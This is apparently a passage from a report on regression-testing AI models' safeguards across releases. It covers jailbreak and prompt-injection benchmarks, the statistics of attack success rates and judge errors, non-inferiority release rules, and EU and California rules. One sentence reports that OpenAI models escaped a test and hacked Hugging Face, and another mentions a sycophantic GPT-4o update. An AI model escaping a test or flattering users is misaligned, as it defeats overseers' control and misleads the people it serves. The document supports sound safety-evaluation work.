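According to MLCommons, JBDistill regenerates its prompts to resist contamination, while SORRY-Bench restricts access to its data and numbers the versions. Regenerating prompts makes it harder to compare model releases, because the new prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones. The developer can solve this by running the old and new models on the same new prompts, if it has kept the old model.

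### Recurring tests in system cards

Developers publish some of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic tests its models on clear violations of its rules, ambiguous requests and long conversations, and has its models grade the answers with some human review. Anthropic also reports refusals of harmless requests. According to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has separate sections on agents and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

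Safety tests change from one system card to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced harder tests. Two months later, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a category on illegal drugs, split one category in two and merged two others, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of that card's appendix. Such changes keep tests relevant, but they can make results impossible to compare with those of earlier models unless the developer also runs those models on the new tests.

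Mythos Preview gave harmless answers to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points below Opus 4.6. Its failure rate was nearly three times as high, at about 2.2% compared with 0.8%. The difference looks small in the original scores because both are close to 100%.

FAR.AI, an outside evaluator, compared recent versions of several developers' models. It found no universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, or on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Between Grok 4.3 and 4.5, the number of jailbreaks in the expert's set that worked on biological weapons fell from ten to zero, while results on the other four subjects stayed about the same or got worse. Grok's developer may have strengthened the safeguards for biological weapons without blocking the jailbreak techniques themselves.

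### What is still missing

| Part of the suite | MLCommons | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts that developers haven't seen | Yes, but on public requests | Yes, mostly from public techniques |
| Harmless requests in jailbreak form | No | No |
| Beyond English text | No | Translations and text in images |
| Agents that use tools | No | No |
| Adaptive search | No | No |
| Same model with and without filters | No | No |
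| Successive versions | No | Claude, GPT and Grok |

The harmless requests matter most for interpreting the scores. MLCommons warns that a developer could score well by training a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, and says it may test for this in future.

Neither project publishes a history for each jailbreak that shows which versions it worked on, what the developer changed and whether the change lasted. FAR.AI's counts for Grok don't show how many of the jailbreaks that worked on 4.3 also worked on 4.5. Compiling these histories wouldn't require new kinds of tests. MLCommons already keeps private records of where each attack came from, how it works and how its staff validated it. If it also kept the results for every version and the evidence for every fix, auditors could track a weakness across a model family while the prompt stayed private.

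## Deciding from test results whether a new version is safe to release

A regression suite gives a developer success rates for an old and a new version of a model. A difference between the rates may reflect a real change in the model, but chance or errors by the judge can also produce one, and a small suite can miss a serious failure. Before seeing the results, the developer should therefore write a release rule that accounts for these errors.

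### Chance differences

Suppose an attack gets the murderer's name out of the detective chatbot on 20% of attempts. The publisher tries it once on version 2.0 and once on version 2.1, which happens to be identical. The chance that the two results differ is

2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

The publisher would think it had fixed the attack in half of these cases and lost a safeguard in the other half. More attempts reduce the error slowly. With 100 attempts on each version, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 percentage points, so two identical versions would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. With 1,000 attempts, the standard error falls to 1.8 points.

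To measure a whole weakness class, the publisher needs many different attacks, because repeating one attack only shows how well that attack works. Suppose half the attacks in a class always work and the other half never do. Trying 100 of them ten times each gives 1,000 attempts, but the standard error of the success rate is still 5 points because the repeats add no information. A tester who treated all 1,000 attempts as independent would wrongly calculate a standard error of 1.6 points.

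### Failures too rare to see

An attack that never succeeds in testing may still work occasionally. The highest success rate that is reasonably compatible with n failures in a row, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 failures, the true rate could still be about 1%. If it is, an attacker with 100 independent tries succeeds with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Under the slightly stricter method that Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) use in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, even 4,000 trials without a failure leave an upper limit of 0.092% on the failure rate. At that rate, someone with 1,000 tries would succeed about 60% of the time. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of success, a tester would need about 5,800 trials without a failure. Real attackers also change their prompts after each refusal,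 so they may succeed more often than these estimates.

### Comparing answers to the same items

Suppose the publisher sends 1,000 requests for the murderer's name to both versions. Version 2.0 reveals it 100 times and version 2.1 reveals it 118 times. If these were two separate samples, the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.20). But the requests were the same, so the publisher can look at the flips. On 30 requests the chatbot went from safe to unsafe, and on 12 it went from unsafe to safe. McNemar's test uses only these 42:

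(30 − 12)² ÷ (30 + 12) = 7.7

This gives a p-value of about 0.005, meaning that if flips were equally likely in both directions, an imbalance at least this large would occur about once in 200 comparisons. An exact version of the test, which treats each flip as a coin toss, gives 0.008. The other 958 requests had the same result on both versions, so they provide no evidence about which is safer.

Both versions need fresh runs, because choosing requests by their earlier results would bias the comparison. The results apply only to these two models. *BRIDGE* (2026) explains that comparing two training procedures requires training several models with each, so a bad result for version 2.1 doesn't prove that its new procedure is worse in general.

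### Errors by the judge

When attacks rarely succeed, most of the measured rate can come from the judge's mistakes. Suppose the true success rate is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones:

measured rate = 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

Nearly three quarters of the flagged answers are safe. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the measured rate would rise only to 8.4%, so a serious regression would look like a small one. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

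true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (share of harmful answers caught − false positive rate)

This recovers the 2%, but only if the error rates are accurate. Assuming a false positive rate of 4% would give a corrected figure of 3.1%, and assuming 6% would give 0.8%. Having people check the flagged answers is more reliable. Out of 1,000 answers, they would read the 67 flagged ones and confirm 18 as harmful, but miss the two harmful ones that the judge had passed.

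A judge can also be wrong about one particular kind of answer. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of prompts and filters that wraps around a chat model without changing its weights. In some tests, Khan and colleagues hid instructions in a document and checked whether the model obeyed them, but the judge model counted summaries that merely mentioned a hidden instruction as obedience. In one round of tests, GPT-5.3-Codex appeared to obey 18% of hidden instructions without the wrapper. With a corrected judge and new test items, it obeyed none, and Khan and colleagues concluded that the wrapper's apparent benefit on these attacks was largely an artefact. A developer that stores full answers as well as scores can judge the old version's answers again whenever it changes the judge.

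### Failing to find harm

A developer might release a new version whenever its tests find no significant increase in harm. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gets the burden of proof backwards. Let d be the measured rise in the attack success rate, SE its standard error, and ε the largest rise the developer will accept. The two possible rules differ by one sign:

no detected harm: release if d − 1.645 × SE ≤ ε

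non-inferiority: release if d + 1.645 × SE ≤ ε

For the 1,000 requests above, d is 1.8 points and SE is about 0.65. Suppose the publisher tolerates a rise of 1 point. The no-detected-harm rule allows the release of version 2.1 because the lower confidence bound, 0.7, is below 1, even though McNemar's test showed that this version is less safe than its predecessor. The non-inferiority rule blocks the release because the upper bound, 2.9, is above 1.

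The no-detected-harm rule also rewards poor testing, because a smaller test has a larger standard error and is easier to pass. Zhang and colleagues considered an update whose true damage was four times the tolerance, measured with a standard error of twice the tolerance. They calculated that it would pass the no-detected-harm rule 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule 0.08% of the time.

With few test items, better statistics help only a little. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated tests of 20 to 200 items for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. A simple comparison of pass rates promoted 29–42% of the candidates that had become worse. A statistical gate that blocked candidates when a regression looked probable enough still promoted 22–35%.

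Non-inferiority testing has the opposite drawback of blocking good updates when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues tried it on small networks that read handwritten digits. In one experiment, the proposed updates averaged 95.4–95.7% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the old network. They all failed the non-inferiority test because the test data had only 35 to 37 examples of each digit.

### Many categories and repeated attempts

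A suite with 20 categories gives many chances for a false alarm. If each category has a 5% chance of one, independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 categories each has to reach 0.25%. This helps identify which categories have changed. Khan and colleagues made 18 paired comparisons across six models and found two p-values below 0.05 (0.035 and 0.036). Chance alone would likely produce about one such result, and neither would meet the corrected threshold.

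The same correction can do harm when it is used in a release decision. It makes damage harder to detect, so an update more easily passes a rule that only requires that no harm be detected. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, one category was slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. The update passed the rule 92.7% of the time when that was the only category and 99.7% when there were 32.

A non-inferiority rule that requires every category to pass needs no correction for the number of categories. If one category is unsafe, the update passes only if the test for that category gives a false pass, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the simulation with 32 categories, the unsafe update passed 2.6% of the time. But safe updates often fail under this rule. If a safe version has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent categories, it passes all of them only 36% of the time.

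The permitted error rate needs a correction when a developer makes repeated attempts. Suppose the publisher retrains the chatbot after every failure and tests it again. If ten candidates in a row are unsafe and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 unsafe candidates, and an unsafe candidate was released 97.5% of the time. Dividing the permitted error among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A developer that expects up to ten attempts could allow each one an error rate of 0.5% and use new test items each time.

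Tolerances also add up over successive releases. If each version is allowed to be 1 point worse than the last, the model could be 10 points worse than the original after ten updates. The developer can prevent this by also comparing each release with one fixed older version.

### A release rule

The publisher's rule for a more dangerous product than a detective chatbot might look like this:

| Part of the suite | Condition for release |
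|---|---|
| Severe archive entries | No confirmed success in 300 tries of each entry |
| Every other category | Upper 95% limit on the rise in ASR is below 1 point |
| Harmless requests | Upper 95% limit on the rise in refusals is below 2 points |
| Exceptions | A named manager gives written reasons and an end date |

For severe entries, one successful attack is enough to stop the release, because a single harmful answer could do great damage. A person has to confirm the success first, since an automated judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe answers would raise about 15 false alarms in 300 tries. Even if all 300 tries fail, the attack could still work 1% of the time.

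Written exceptions are for cases where releasing the new version is safer than waiting, for example when it fixes a serious weakness but refuses slightly too often. Without a formal procedure for such cases, staff may quietly drop the test that the new version failed.

When an update fails testing, the procedure proposed by Zhang and colleagues keeps the old version in service. That is sensible if the old version is safe, but a newly discovered attack may work on both. Blocking the new version then does not protect users from that attack, and the developer needs a filter or some other fix for the model already in use. Comparison with the old version can also be too lenient. The same attack success rate may mean more harm if the new version is more capable, so the developer needs absolute limits as well as limits relative to the old version.

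### The Enmo gate

In *Enmo Safety*, Khan and colleagues at Intel recorded each decision their gate made. In each round, a model analyzed recent failures and proposed one small change to the wrapper. The gate compared the old and new wrappers on about 90 attacks and 30 harmless requests. It accepted a change if unsafe answers didn't increase, refusals of harmless requests rose by no more than 2 points, and at least one of the two fell.

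The gate initially rejected a good change because one test result was missing. The old and new wrappers had each produced one unsafe answer, but a platform error had removed one of the new wrapper's results. The gate therefore treated the difference between 1 in 90 (1.11%) for the old wrapper and 1 in 89 (1.12%) for the new one as a rise in harm. Khan and colleagues changed the gate to compare only items with results for both wrappers, and the new wrapper then passed. It had reduced refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7%.

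Dropping incomplete pairs is reasonable when results go missing at random. But if a system tends to time out on long harmful answers, dropping those items would hide failures. A developer should first rerun the missing items, then report how many are still missing.

The gate made more important mistakes because its test was small. It had accepted two changes after testing them only on Claude Haiku 4.5. After the changes, harmful requests from a separate set of test items succeeded 2.7% of the time on that model, compared with 1.3% with the original wrapper and 0% without a wrapper. On GPT-5.3-Codex, which the gate hadn't tested, the rates were 10.7%, 5.3% and 1.3%. With only 150 items, none of the before-and-after differences was statistically significant, but a developer shouldn't treat that as evidence that the changes were safe.

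Khan and colleagues then required every change to pass on both models. Under this stricter rule, they rejected a redesign because unsafe answers on Haiku rose from two to three. On 290 new items, the rejected redesign produced no unsafe answers on GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 1.9% for the accepted wrapper, and the two tied on Haiku. The rule may have excluded the better version because of a single answer. Khan and colleagues kept the rejection because one run wasn't enough to justify reversing it, and said confirming the result would require another unseen set.

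They also made the kind of exception a release rule should cover. Wrapper version 22 closed a gap that let disguised requests get more permissive treatment, but it increased refusals of harmless tool-use tasks. They adopted it after review without running it through the gate, and disclosed both facts. One command restores version 21.

These were changes to a wrapper, so the underlying model stayed the same. Retraining a model could change its answer to any item, which would probably produce more flips in both directions and require a larger test.

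### Cost and screening

The non-inferiority rule determines much of the cost. Suppose two versions are equally safe, but random sampling makes 4% of items flip. To have an 80% chance of showing that the rise is below 1 point, a tester needs about 2,500 items in each category. For a suite with 50 severe entries, ten other categories and 1,000 harmless requests, the number of conversations is then

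50 × 300 + 10 × 2,500 × 2 + 1,000 × 2 = 67,000

The last two terms are doubled because both versions answer those items. With the judge described earlier, people would have to check about 4,100 flagged answers. At two minutes each, that is nearly 140 hours of work, some of it by specialists who can recognise dangerous information.

A developer can avoid much of this testing by running a short screen first. If an attack works 10% of the time, 50 tries have a 99.5% chance of revealing it, and the developer can reject the candidate without further tests. But if the attack works 1% of the time, 50 tries have only a 39% chance of revealing it. A candidate that passes the screen therefore still needs the full suite before release.

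Helm and colleagues' map of model behaviour could serve as another screen because it needs only a few prompts, but a model with a good average can still have one severe weakness.

### European rules on changed models

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

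Developers of the most advanced models can meet their obligations by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must complete a full risk assessment and report on it to the AI Office.

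A developer must assess a model again if a later change materially undermines the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Further post-training, new tools or more computing power for each answer could all do this. If the change was deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It may reuse parts of the previous assessment that are still appropriate. For its most capable models, the developer must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

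The Code reduces these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have passed a full assessment, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm.
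- The model scores no higher than the earlier one on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to suspect an increase.

A model that qualifies doesn't need testing by independent outsiders, and its developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the report. But the required tests measure ability, not resistance to jailbreaks. A point release that is no more capable than its predecessor but has lost a fix during training could pass them, and if nobody had rerun the old attack, the developer would know of no difference in the safeguards. The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, but a regression suite would be much better evidence, especially since Fan and colleagues found that safety scores often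 change between generations.

The Code is stricter about full assessments, for which developers must run rigorous, reproducible tests of whether safeguards hold up against jailbreaks. Its examples of rigour include large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, and keeping test data out of training. Developers also need permission to train on independent evaluators' prompts, which helps keep outside tests secret. But the Code doesn't specify how many jailbreak attempts to make or what success rate is acceptable.

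### California's law and developers' own frameworks

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators.

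The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. The law also doesn't require a comparison with the previous version or a test of old attacks. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which excludes many jailbreaks. If testers find a jailbreak and nobody gets hurt, that alone is not an incident the developer has to report.

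State laws may change some of this. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, after its models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California has since adopted laws that set standards for independent audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

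The EU Code and SB 53 leave much of the decision about when to retest to developers' own frameworks. A retesting threshold based on new dangerous abilities could miss an update like the sycophantic GPT-4o, which changed the model's behaviour without obviously making it more capable. A framework could close this gap by requiring a quick regression screen after every change to the weights, filters or system prompt, and the full test suite before releasing any changed model. Developers could also publish the limits a new version must meet, so that outsiders can tell when they have made an exception.
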